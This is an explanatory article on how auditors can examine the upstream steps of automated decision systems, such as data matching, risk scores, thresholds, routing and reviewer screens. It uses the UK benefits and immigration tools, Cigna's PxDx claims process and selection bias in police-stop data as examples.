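# Auditing how automated decisions are shaped before the final approval

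## How an automated decision is built up and what an audit examines

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to prepare them for a person's approval. Public bodies use it to pay benefits and pick tax returns for inspection, employers to shortlist applicants, and insurers to approve treatment. When a member of staff makes the final decision, software has already compared the application with other records, scored it and assigned it to a queue.

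The *final decision point* is the moment when a person or system formally grants, refuses or selects. An *upstream step* is any earlier step that affects which cases, information or options reach that point. The *decision path* is the whole sequence, from the intake of a case to its final decision.

Concern about the steps before a final decision is older than AI. A clerk who chose which petitions went into a minister's box shaped the minister's decisions without making any of them. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how decisions also depend on earlier steps in companies that use no AI. The board sets a strategy, management turns it into rules, and front-line staff apply the rules and use their discretion in cases the rules don't cover. A bad outcome for a customer can start at any of these levels. When a company automates, part of the front-line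 work passes to developers, who encode management's objectives, and to models, which derive precise rules from data. The paper also includes systems that automate only an intermediate decision.

### One claim, from intake to record

Suppose a woman who has just lost her job applies online to a benefits office. The office is invented, but each step below has counterparts in real systems.

At intake she fills in a form about her household, rent, savings and bank account. Later steps will miss anything the form leaves out unless another record supplies it. In the next step, data matching, software compares her answers with other sources, such as tax or housing records. Her former employer has not yet reported that she left, so the payroll data still list her as employed, and the software attaches a mismatch flag to the claim.

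A statistical model then uses the claim's details, including the flag, to produce a risk score, an estimate of how likely the claim is to be fraudulent or wrong. Developers build the model from past claims whose outcomes the office knows, so the score reflects earlier staff decisions, including mistakes.

The office has set a *threshold*, the score above or below which it treats a case differently. Her score is above the threshold, so her claim goes to a review team, while a claim with a score below it goes straight to payment. Sending cases to different queues, staff or levels of scrutiny is called *routing*.

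The review queue also has a *ranking*, an order that affects whom staff look at first, or at all. The office might sort cases by score, waiting time or the amount at stake. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model for a related purpose in the online journal where benefit claimants write to their case managers. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, the model predicts from the words of a message whether the sender may be at risk of harm, so that case managers can answer urgent messages sooner. It replaced manual flags, which took more than 24 hours to add.

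Her claim now reaches a *reviewer*, the person who examines a case and approves, changes or rejects the proposed outcome. He starts from a summary on his screen that shows her name, the amount, the mismatch flag, perhaps the score and perhaps a few lines of software-written text. Her employer's letter confirming the redundancy may be on that first screen or three clicks away.

He approves or refuses the claim, which is the final decision point. The office then stores the outcome with a date, a reason and his name, and notifies her. Real systems may skip some of these steps or reorder them, and one program may carry out several at once.

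### A real system and an invented one

DWP uses a process of this kind for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. An advance supports a new claimant until the first regular payment and cannot exceed the estimated amount of that payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes a model that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go in real time to an employee, who approves or declines them. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, staff review claimants whose score is above a threshold. DWP withholds details of the system's architecture and the scale of its use under an exemption in freedom of information law.

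The DWP employee sees less than the reviewer in the invented office might. The referral carries no risk rating, and DWP does not tell the employee that a model made it. Some of the referrals are a random control group, which DWP mixes in to counter bias among reviewers. DWP also measures the model against this group, and in 2024–25 the model was about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection.

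DWP writes that the model involves no automated decision-making, because a person decides every request that it refers. The same record also mentions requests "approved automatically". These are requests that neither the model nor any other fraud control picks out, and they go to payment without a reviewer, whether or not a particular law would call that automated decision-making.

DWP reviews advances selectively because of their volume. It paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, according to its July 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Before DWP introduced the model and other data-driven controls, every new claimant had to attend a face-to-face appointment to receive an advance. DWP argues that demanding evidence from everyone would be inefficient and create extra steps for legitimate claimants.

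The invented benefits office works in much the same way. It receives 10,000 claims and uses a risk score to send 3,000 of them to reviewers, who refuse 900. The office pays the other 7,000 without review. These are *unreviewed cases*, which no reviewer examined because an earlier step settled them or set them aside.

### Audit, evidence, scope and assurance

In its current guidance, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an *audit* as a systematic, independent and documented process in which auditors gather objective evidence and judge how far it shows that certain criteria are met. The criteria are the requirements that auditors compare the evidence against, such as laws, policies, procedures and contracts. For the benefits office, they would include the rules on who is entitled to payment and the office's own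 rules on who may refuse a claim.

*Audit evidence* consists of verifiable records, statements of fact and other information relevant to the audit criteria. ISO expects most of it to come from samples, since auditors have limited time and money. In the United States, the auditing standards of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) require sufficient and appropriate evidence, meaning evidence that gives a reasonable basis for the findings. They also define audit risk as the possibility that the auditors' conclusions are improper or incomplete. Auditors can reduce this risk by widening the scope, bringing in specialists or looking for other kinds of evidence.

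*Audit scope* is the set of activities, units, locations and records that auditors examine, and the period they cover. GAO ties scope to the audit's objectives, which it treats as questions for the auditors to answer. The 3,000 reviewed claims may be enough to determine whether the benefits office's reviewers applied the rules correctly, but the scope has to include all 10,000 claims if the question is whether the office paid the right people. Auditors can often adjust the scope as they learn more, though not always where a statute has fixed it.

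According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, the results of an audit depend on which parts of a system the auditor examines and at what stage in the system's life. DWP's fairness assessment of the advances model, which is an internal assessment and not an independent audit, gives a small example. It measures the share of scored requests that the model marks as high risk and, separately, the share of those high-risk requests that a human decision maker then confirms as fraudulent. DWP found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, while staff rejected referred requests from the two groups at equivalent rates, so the disparity appears only in the first measure. DWP treated the mismatch as a reason to retrain the model, but judged it reasonable to keep the model running.

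*Assurance* is a wider term than audit. In accounting, APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014) defines it as work in which a practitioner collects enough evidence to state a conclusion that gives the users of some information, other than the party responsible for it, more confidence in that information. For AI, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses the word for ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy a system is, and treats auditing as one specialism of assurance.

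Researchers differ on where "audit" ends and "assurance" begins. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" only for a check on outcomes, done mostly after an organisation has put a system into use. It uses "assurance" for work that also covers the processes behind the outcomes and continues throughout the system's life. The paper acknowledges that other researchers call that broader work an audit too. ISO's definition allows the broader use because it doesn't limit the criteria or the evidence to outcomes. On that reading, an examination of routing rules or thresholds is an audit if the auditors are independent and have criteria to apply.

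Audits also differ in who carries them out. An organisation conducts an internal audit itself or has someone do so on its behalf. External audits come from interested outside parties, such as customers, or from independent bodies. A regulatory audit is an external audit by a public authority with legal powers. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) gives inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration as an example of evaluation by a government agency.

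Internal auditors know the systems and can access the data, but Lam and colleagues report a growing consensus that conflicts of interest can undermine what these auditors tell outsiders. External auditors are freer to criticise but may see less. The UK government notes that firms under audit may withhold information for commercial reasons or because they are unsure what the auditor needs.

External reviewers can also rely on work done by the organisation under review. In August 2026, the IMA, which monitors the rights of European citizens in Britain after Brexit, published a decision on the advances model. In reaching it, the IMA discussed DWP's own fairness assessment with the department and drew on assurances from other organisations (IMA, 2026). It also had a National Audit Office report that had looked at machine learning in advance claims. To judge how independent such a conclusion is,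 a reader needs to know which parts of it came from the department's own account.

### The three usual checks

Auditors who examine individual decisions usually start with three checks on the final decision. They first check whether the outcome was right under the rules. In the benefits office, an auditor might take a sample of the 900 refusals, work through each file afresh and see whether the answer is the same. The auditor then checks the name on each decision against the list of staff who may refuse claims and any limits on the amounts they may decide. Finally, the auditor checks that each file contains the evidence the reviewer relied on, the reason for the decision, its date and a copy of the notice to the claimant.

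A *final-point audit* starts at the final decision and makes these checks. An *upstream audit* makes the same checks and also examines the earlier steps. The file on a single decision may hold little about those steps.

There are good reasons to start with the final decision, which is defined in law. In Britain, the *Social Security Act 1998* gave the Secretary of State the functions of the adjudication officers who had previously decided claims. Under UK government guidance for the staff who now act as decision makers, a decision is valid as soon as the decision maker has properly recorded it, although it takes full effect only on notification. A decision that proves inaccurate can be changed by revision, by supersession (a new decision that replaces the old one) or on appeal. A risk score has no comparable standing. Claimants can appeal against a decision on an advance in the usual way,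 but DWP offers no separate process for challenging the model.

The decision also leaves a record that other institutions accept as proof. Under older UK government guidance, a specifically authorised officer could sign a certificate on behalf of the Secretary of State confirming that a document was the record of a decision, for instance for an appeal. Staff were not to produce a certificate without evidence that someone had made or recorded the decision. An auditor who starts from such records knows how many decisions there are and can sample from a complete list.

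Finally, the decision belongs to a named person with a defined job, the approver at the end of a chain of authority that runs from the board through management to the front line. The auditor can ask the approver why the claim failed. Caetano and colleagues observe that auditors used to questioning people may struggle to get the same answer from an automated system, particularly one that keeps no record of its reasons.

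## What checks at the final decision can and cannot show

### Whether the outcome was right

Redoing past decisions is the most direct way to find out whether reviewers apply the rules correctly. If an auditor redoes 100 of the benefits office's 900 refusals and disagrees with eight, the review team has a problem, and the office may owe money to eight named people. With a larger sample, the auditor can put a margin of error on the error rate, compare reviewers, and compare this year's results with last year's. If the sample also includes some of the 2,100 claims paid after review, the auditor can find wrong payments too.

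All of this concerns only the 3,000 claims that reached a reviewer. Software picked those claims because they looked risky, so they probably differ from the other 7,000. Statisticians call this *selection*, meaning that the way cases enter a record makes them differ from the cases left out. An error rate for the reviewed claims therefore can't be applied to the rest.

Selection distorts an audit most when the auditor compares groups of people. Suppose half of the 10,000 claimants are in group A and half are in group B.

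| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged and reviewed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Refused | 300 | 600 |
| Refused, as a share of reviewed claims | 30% | 30% |
| Refused, as a share of all claims | 6% | 12% |

An auditor who starts from the review files finds a refusal rate of 30% in both groups and no sign of unequal treatment. But the office flagged 20% of claims in group A for review and 40% in group B, so it refused 6% of all claims in group A (20% × 30%) and 12% in group B (40% × 30%). The whole gap comes from the flagging. Flagging also burdened claimants who were eventually paid, since 700 of them in group A and 1,400 in group B had to go through a review first.

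These figures alone do not prove that the office treats group B unfairly, because true ineligibility may differ between the groups. If 300 people in group A and 600 in group B were ineligible, and the reviewers found all of them, then every outcome is correct. If 600 people in each group were ineligible, every refusal is still correct, but the office caught every ineligible person in group B and paid 300 ineligible people in group A without reviewing their claims. The review files would be the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the auditor needs a separate sample of the unreviewed claims to estimate how many were ineligible.

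### The same problem in police records

*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) works out the mathematics of selection for police stops. Researchers usually test whether police use more force against minority civilians by comparing stopped minority civilians with stopped white civilians, because police records omit people whom officers saw but did not stop. If officers stop minority civilians on weaker grounds, the two groups are not alike. In the paper's simplest example, officers stop white people only when they see them commit a serious crime such as assault, but stop non-white people whatever they are doing. The stopped white people then pose more of a threat on average, and officers use force against a larger share of them, so a researcher who compares the two groups would report a bias against white people.

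The correction needs three quantities. Let *m* be the share of stopped minority civilians against whom officers used force, and *w* the same share for stopped white civilians. Let *ρ* (rho) be the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. The usual comparison is *m* − *w*. Now imagine a white civilian in place of each stopped minority civilian, in the same circumstances. In a share 1 − *ρ* of the cases the officer still makes the stop and uses force at the rate *w*. In the remaining cases there is no stop and so no force. The rate of force would be (1 − *ρ*)*w*, and the effect of race among the stopped minority civilians is:

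*m* − (1 − *ρ*)*w* = (*m* − *w*) + *ρw*

The usual comparison is therefore too low by *ρw* whenever police discriminate in whom they stop.

The same formula applies to the benefits office, with refusal in place of force. Both groups have a 30% refusal rate among reviewed claims, so *m* − *w* is zero. If the two groups are alike in everything that bears on eligibility, the software would have flagged only half of the 2,000 people in group B had they belonged to group A, so *ρ* is 0.5. The effect is 0.5 × 30%, or 15 percentage points, which amounts to 300 refusals over 2,000 reviewed claims. An auditor who has only the review files cannot detect them.

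The result depends on the assumptions that every use of force appears in the records and that officers never stop a white civilian whom they would not have stopped if that person were a minority. Another assumption is that officers encounter minority and white civilians in comparable situations, after adjusting for recorded circumstances such as place and time. Knox and colleagues call this last assumption strong and point out that nobody can test it without data on people whom police did not stop.

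They applied the method to about 5 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had also studied. For *ρ* they used two earlier analyses of New York stops. One, by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss, implied that 32% of the stops of Black civilians could not be explained by differences in criminality between racial groups, as measured by past arrests. The other, by Goel, Rao and Shroff, implied that the share was at least 34%. Police used force against Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times in the period. The usual comparison gives an estimate that about 10% of these incidents were due to discrimination, and the corrected estimate is 39%.

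Knox and colleagues have since corrected two errors. In an *Erratum* (2020), they changed one comparison in the text from eleven times larger to nine times larger. In a *Corrigendum* (2026), they reported that a coding mistake had set *ρ* at 0.35 instead of 0.32 for Black civilians in one table. The corrected estimates differ slightly, but the conclusions are unchanged.

Knox and colleagues have a more fundamental disagreement with Fryer, who had argued that regression can recover the effect of race if race is as good as randomly assigned given the control variables. They reply that even perfect controls leave the bias in place, because the stopped white civilians provide no information about stops that would never have happened.

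A narrower question is whether an officer who has already made a stop would have used less force on a white civilian. A researcher can answer this from stop records only if they contain everything that influenced both the stop and the force. Knox and colleagues find this implausible for policing, where an officer's suspicion or sense of threat goes largely unrecorded. Records this complete are more plausible in a benefits office whose software stores the inputs and the rule behind each flag. But an auditor who collects those inputs is already examining a step before the final decision.

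Unequal outcomes at the end of a process are a reason to examine its earlier steps. In the data that Goel and colleagues used, 3.8% of stops of white suspects turned up evidence of the suspected crime, against 2.5% of stops of Black suspects. Suppose that stops which officers would have made regardless of race succeed 3.8% of the time. To pull the average down to 2.5%, extra stops would have to make up at least 34% of all stops of Black suspects, even if those extra stops never found anything. In the benefits office, where the refusal rates are equal, the same calculation gives a minimum of zero, but equal rates don't rule out a problem in the earlier steps. The same limit applies to DWP's finding that staff rejected referred requests from UK and non-UK nationals at equivalent rates.

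Knox and colleagues also say that most of the difficulty would go away if researchers knew how many people of each group officers encountered. Researchers could then multiply the share of those people who were stopped by the rate of force among those stopped, as in the calculation that produced 6% and 12%. Police rarely have that count, so the paper proposes using highway cameras to record a sample of passing cars, whether or not officers pull them over. A benefits office already has the equivalent in its list of applications, and an auditor can use it if the audit's scope includes it.

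Comparing how often the office flags people in each group does not show whether the flag finds ineligible people. If the office flagged 30% of each group by lottery, the rates would match. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, makes this criticism of hiring audits. Vendors advertise that their software has passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors test whether the software predicts job performance. He cites a video-interview tool that gave the same recording a much higher score after someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

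### Whether the approver had authority

Comparing the name on a decision with the list of authorised staff shows whether the office allowed that person to make it. This guards against clerks refusing claims they have no authority to decide. In many systems an unauthorised decision has no legal force, so the check can matter a great deal to the claimant.

A reviewer can have the right to decide without the means to do so. The reviewer in the benefits office is allowed to reject whatever the software proposes, but to use that right he needs a few minutes for the claim, access to the employer's letter that explains the mismatch flag, and a way to act on his doubts, such as asking the claimant for more evidence. Without these, his approval may be a formality, but a check of his name against the list will still pass.

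The American health insurer Cigna is in court over a dispute of this kind. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna has a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it considers each one medically necessary. When a provider bills for something on the list, software compares the diagnosis code on the claim with the accepted ones. Cigna pays if the code matches one of them. Otherwise, the claim goes to one of Cigna's medical directors, who are physicians, as a proposed denial.

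According to internal records that ProPublica examined, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that average. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica they signed denials in batches without opening patient files, and one said 50 claims took ten seconds.

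An auditor who checked only whether the signer had authority would have found nothing wrong. Insurance rules in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and a company doctor had signed each denial. The choice of what to put on the list mattered more, and company officials made it before the doctors signed. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for without review. Its officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added the test.

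Cigna disputes the account. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay clinicians faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a longer statement, Cigna put the number at about 50 and said it automatically pays 94% of the claims subject to the process. The check takes place after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from receiving care, and a provider can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code. In the same statement, Cigna described the software as simple sorting technology that uses no algorithms or AI. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

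The 94% and the 1.2 seconds could both be accurate, because an auditor can't infer from the share of claims that software pays how doctors handle the rest. The dispute over the word "algorithm" makes little difference, since a list of matching codes is an upstream step whatever it is called.

It is harder to tell whether a quick denial is wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that it let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. If he is right, most of the denials would pass a check on outcomes. One that failed was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

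A single reversal doesn't establish an error rate, and appeals in general are a poor guide to one. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, and those who do may have stronger cases than those who don't. ProPublica later reported a congressional committee's figures on a separate process, Cigna's approval of treatment in advance under its Medicare Advantage plans. Patients appealed about one in five of those denials, and about 80% of the appeals succeeded. Nobody can tell from this how many of the other denials were wrong, because the appealed denials aren't a random sample either.

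The lawsuit is more about who made the decision than whether it was right. Cigna members sued in July 2023, arguing among other things that their health plans promised a medical director's judgement but that they got a software match with a signature. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed part of the case in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). According to the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, the court dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but allowed some plaintiffs to continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the court let these claims continue because Cigna itself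 required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care.

In the scheduling report, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and could approve the denial if they agreed. Cigna says they could work quickly because the policies already contained the medical evidence. The plaintiffs call this process rubber-stamping.

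No court had settled the point by August 2026, when the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then two named plaintiffs remained, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a similar case was under way in Connecticut. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' brief on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

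Sign-off can also become a formality without anyone planning it. *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach's post on the University of Oxford law faculty's blog, describes how a tool that a company introduces to support decisions can in practice determine them, because staff defer to its output. Experiments can test how strongly a proposed answer sways reviewers who do have time to think.

Near the final decision, an auditor can find some signs that approval was only a formality. Time stamps, the number of cases each reviewer handles per day and the share of proposals reviewers reject are all useful, and none requires access to a model. However, these records are seldom in the claim file. ProPublica got its counts from a spreadsheet in which Cigna tracked its doctors' monthly totals. A fast approval is not conclusive evidence. If a rule leaves no room for judgement, a second may be long enough to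 confirm that a code is missing from a list. The auditor then has to ask whether the law or the contract required judgement.

### Whether the file is complete

A complete file lets someone else follow the decision. An appeal tribunal can see which evidence the reviewer relied on, and the claimant can learn from the notice what to contest and by when. Missing reasons are also a warning, since a reviewer who could not write down why he refused a claim may not have had a reason.

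A file counts as complete if it has everything on the checklist, though, and the checklist covers only what the reviewer had in front of him. The benefits office's file on a refused claim may hold every required item, all of them accurate, and still not record that nobody opened the employer's letter, which was three clicks away, or that the claim would have gone straight to payment under a slightly higher threshold. In DWP's handling of advances, this gap is by design, because employees don't know about the model and so can't mention it in their notes.

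The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies rules to the department's records and recommends which immigration action staff should consider next, listing the results in order of priority. A member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents on the tool after a year of freedom of information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

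Officials have to give a reason only when they reject a recommendation. This makes accepting less work, and Privacy International argues that officials with heavy caseloads have every reason to rubber-stamp. An auditor can assess the reasons given for rejections, but can't distinguish an official who studied a case and agreed from one who accepted the recommendation without studying it, because the file is complete by the department's own rules either way. Checks at this stage also miss people whom the tool never recommended for action, since there is no recommendation for an official to accept or reject.

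The Home Office says its staff make the decisions. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by Britain's information regulator on a request for documents about IPIC, records the department's position that IPIC only makes recommendations. The department says it encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate and sets no targets for acceptance or rejection. Accepting a recommendation does not by itself trigger any action, because staff still have to enter the action in the main casework system. The department says it checks a random sample of data from a feature or rule once a year. It also told the regulator that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant or refuse an application, or whether to grant bail.

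The ICO accepted this explanation when deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, but it did not rule on whether the use of IPIC was lawful. Privacy International reads the training materials differently, citing references to EU Settlement Scheme cases, bail conditions and deportations. It took the matter back to the ICO in its *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), and attached the IPIC manuals for caseworkers and managers.

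The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a tool can leave every decision to staff and still affect who faces one. The Home Office relied on that effect when it argued for secrecy. It told the regulator that people who knew the criteria could take steps to make their cases extremely low priority and so evade enforcement. That argument works only if a case's priority affects whether enforcement happens. The safeguards the department lists mostly concern what staff do with a recommendation. The annual sample might also test the rules that produced it, depending on what the checkers compare the data with.

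Gaps in a record can also determine who can complain. In the Cigna case, three of the six original plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx because they could not show that the process had been applied to them. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter with the codes and the coverage policy, and that no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely fails to disclose its use of PxDx but had no evidence for this, and the court found no genuine dispute on the point. The finding may well be correct, but it rests on the company's account of its own records, which patients have little means of checking.

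Files can also go out of date. Erpenbach gives the example of a company that adopts a model to summarise documents and later uses it to rank or screen them. The approval on file still refers to summaries, so an auditor who looks only for a valid approval will find one and may miss the new use.

### When a final-point audit is enough

The usual checks are still worth doing. An auditor who knows benefits law can rework 100 refusals without access to a model, help from a data specialist or permission from a vendor. Auditors can also compare the results over time and across offices, even if the offices use different software or none, because they all refuse claims under the same law. If one office has an error rate of 8% and another has 2%, a minister or a court can understand the difference.

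The checks also address a common source of harm. Narayanan argues that the root problem in many of the best-known failures of automated decision-making was a lack of procedural protections such as explanation and appeal. He gives the example of welfare systems that accused people of fraud based on flawed data and gave them no opportunity to appeal. An auditor who looks for a proper reason and a usable notice in each file would quickly notice that such protections were missing. Erpenbach has doubts about paperwork, but she calls approval workflows, audit trails and human oversight the backbone of responsible AI use. She also wants companies to check periodically that a system still does the job they approved.

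When the earlier steps are trivial, an auditor can reasonably check only the final decision. For example, a small licensing office may receive 40 applications a month, and one official may read each in full, in order of arrival. The office uses no score or threshold, and its records include every applicant. An auditor who traced each application's path would do extra work and probably find nothing.

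The auditor does have to confirm that the steps are trivial, and the final files alone can't show this. The auditor can start by comparing the number of cases that came in with the number a reviewer examined. Both numbers are 40 at the licensing office, while at the benefits office 10,000 cases came in and a reviewer examined 3,000. Even when the numbers match, software may have ordered the cases or chosen what appeared on the reviewer's screen, so the auditor should also ask the staff how cases reach them and what they see.

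## Tracing a decision back to its first step

If the staff's answers suggest that an earlier step matters, the auditor has to reconstruct the decision path. The auditor first outlines the path from flow charts and design documents, then tests the outline by following real cases back from final decisions and forward from intake.

### Backward from decisions, forward from intake

To work backward at the benefits office, the auditor might sample 50 of the 900 refusals, 50 of the 2,100 payments after review and 50 of the 7,000 payments without review. For each refusal, the auditor finds out what was on the reviewer's screen and where each item came from. The auditor traces the refusal from the review queue to the score, then to the model version and the data behind it, stopping at information that came from outside the office, such as the claimant's own answer or another agency's record.

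This method explains how a particular outcome came about, so it suits complaints and appeals. But it samples only cases that received a decision, so it misses applications stopped earlier. Suppose the office's web server recorded 10,400 submitted forms, 400 more than the number of claims, because an automated identity check stopped 400 forms before the claims system gave them a number. Those applicants saw a message asking them to try again later, not a refusal, so no sample of decisions, however large, would include them.

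To find them, the auditor draws a random sample from the earliest available list of applicants and follows each one until the applicant is paid, is refused or disappears from the records. The 400 make up 3.8% of the submissions, so a sample of 200 would contain about eight of them, with less than a one in a thousand chance of containing none. If the check had stopped only 20 people, a sample of that size would miss all of them about two times in three. The auditor should therefore also count the cases that enter and leave each step, because a shortfall of 20 shows up in the counts even when the sample misses it.

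The result depends on the starting list. Even the web server's list leaves out people who gave up halfway through the form.

Financial auditors use the same pair of tests. They follow an entry in the accounts back to its invoice to check that the transaction happened, and follow an invoice forward to the accounts to check that nobody left it out.

### What the design documents leave out

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues that records have to capture how people actually use a system, because daily practice tends to depart from the specification. Staff can develop routines that don't appear in the system design. A reviewer at the benefits office might keep a private list of employers whose payroll data always arrive late, and clear their flags without looking. A team leader might pull the oldest claims out of the queue every Friday to meet a target.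 Staff in UK visa centres have kept unofficial risk lists.

The auditor learns about such habits by interviewing staff and watching them work. "Show me the last case you handled" is a better opening than "Do you follow the procedure?", because most people will answer yes to that question. Interviewing people on both sides of a handover also helps, because the sender and the receiver may describe the same case differently. Staff may work more carefully while someone is watching, so the auditor should compare these observations with the system's records from an ordinary week.

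### What to record at each step

The auditor needs the same six items for every step. The table shows them, with invented values, for the claimant whose former employer had not yet reported that she left.

| | Data matching | Risk score | Routing | Summary for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Form, payroll data of 3 March | Form fields, mismatch flag | Score of 0.71 | Claim file with 14 documents |
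| Rule or model version | Matching rule 12 | Model 4.2 | Threshold of 0.65 | Summary tool 2.0 and its instructions |
| Output | Mismatch flag | 0.71 | Review queue | Five lines of text |
| Who set it | Data team | Supplier | Head of fraud control | IT department |
| What it left out | Housing record with a misspelt name | Her written explanation | Claims at or below 0.65, which go to payment | Employer's letter |
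| What the next person or step received | Flag without the payroll date | Score without reasons | Claim without its score | Summary, with the letter three clicks away |

An ordinary system log may cover only the first three rows. TechTarget, a trade publication, distinguishes an audit trail from a decision trail. An audit trail shows what happened, when, and which user or system did it. A decision trail also shows which evidence was available, what the software selected or summarised, and what the reviewer saw. A stored copy of the screen is the most direct evidence of what the reviewer saw. Without one, the auditor can open a similar case in a test version of the software, as long as the layout has not changed since the review.

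### What law and guidance require

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Suppliers and users of these systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Garrigues gives the new dates in its summary, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The obligations start on 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

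Six months is also a short time to keep logs for an audit. If an organisation keeps them only for that minimum period, an auditor who arrives in December will find no logs of a decision made in May. A general duty to record events also may not cover the documents that a summary tool left out.

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) comes closer to the six items in the table. COSO is a joint committee of five professional associations in accounting, finance and auditing, and its guidance is voluntary. COSO advises organisations to store prompts (the instructions to a language model), inputs, outputs, source references, model and configuration versions, and any confidence scores.

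COSO treats prompts, thresholds and retrieval sources as settings, and calls for documented approval of every change to them. It recommends testing routing changes before they go live and documenting the expected routing so that departures can be detected. It also advises against letting the same person configure a system and approve its output. In one example, a system posts accounting entries automatically when its confidence is above a threshold. Changing that threshold requires approval from several people, a log of the change and a later check on a sample of entries.

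The amount of evidence COSO expects depends on how people use the output. Suppose software matches accounting entries to supporting documents. If a manager approves the entries based only on the software's output, the company should keep the prompt, configuration and model version. If the manager redoes the matching, for all items or a sample, less evidence may be enough.

The guidance covers generative AI, meaning software that produces new text, images or other content. It applies to the benefits office's summary tool but not to the data-matching rule. It doesn't explicitly address other kinds of AI, such as the risk model, but COSO considers many of its principles applicable to them.

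### Following the data and reviewing the process

Researchers have proposed more systematic ways to keep a decision traceable. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) starts from data provenance, a record of where data came from, where it went and what happened to it on the way, and applies the idea to chains of connected systems, which may belong to different organisations. Decision provenance covers the inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision and its later effects. At the benefits office, it would show whether a refusal later became training data for the next fraud model. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) includes the state of the workflow among the things to record, which would show an auditor which queue a claim was in at a given time.

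Singh and colleagues describe two ways to capture this information. With *disclosed* provenance, developers write into an application what it should record and when. The record is compact, but it misses whatever the developers did not think of. With *observed* provenance, the underlying platform, such as the operating system, records data flows between applications regardless of how they were designed. It might show that someone copies the review queue into a spreadsheet every Friday, which no developer would have planned for. But the record is so large and complex that it may be hard to use. They expect most organisations to need both, plus manual notes for things software cannot observe, such as an employee's reasons.

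Cobbe and colleagues' *reviewability* framework also covers human decisions that leave no trace in a data flow. They take it from English administrative law, where a court reviewing an official's decision generally asks whether the process was lawful, not whether the outcome was right. For instance, officials must consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant. To check this for an automated system, a reviewer can look at the factors its designers selected, the training data and the inputs to the decision, without understanding how the model works inside.

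The framework divides the process into four stages:

- commissioning, which covers the definition of the problem, the impact assessment and procurement;
- model building, from data collection to testing;
- decision-making, which includes deployment, use and consequences;
- investigation, which covers audits and the disclosure of records.

An auditor at the benefits office would therefore trace the decision back past the claim form to the meeting where managers decided to buy a fraud model, and find out what problem they expected it to solve. If they wanted to cut processing times, a model that catches more fraud but doubles the queue has failed at its original purpose.

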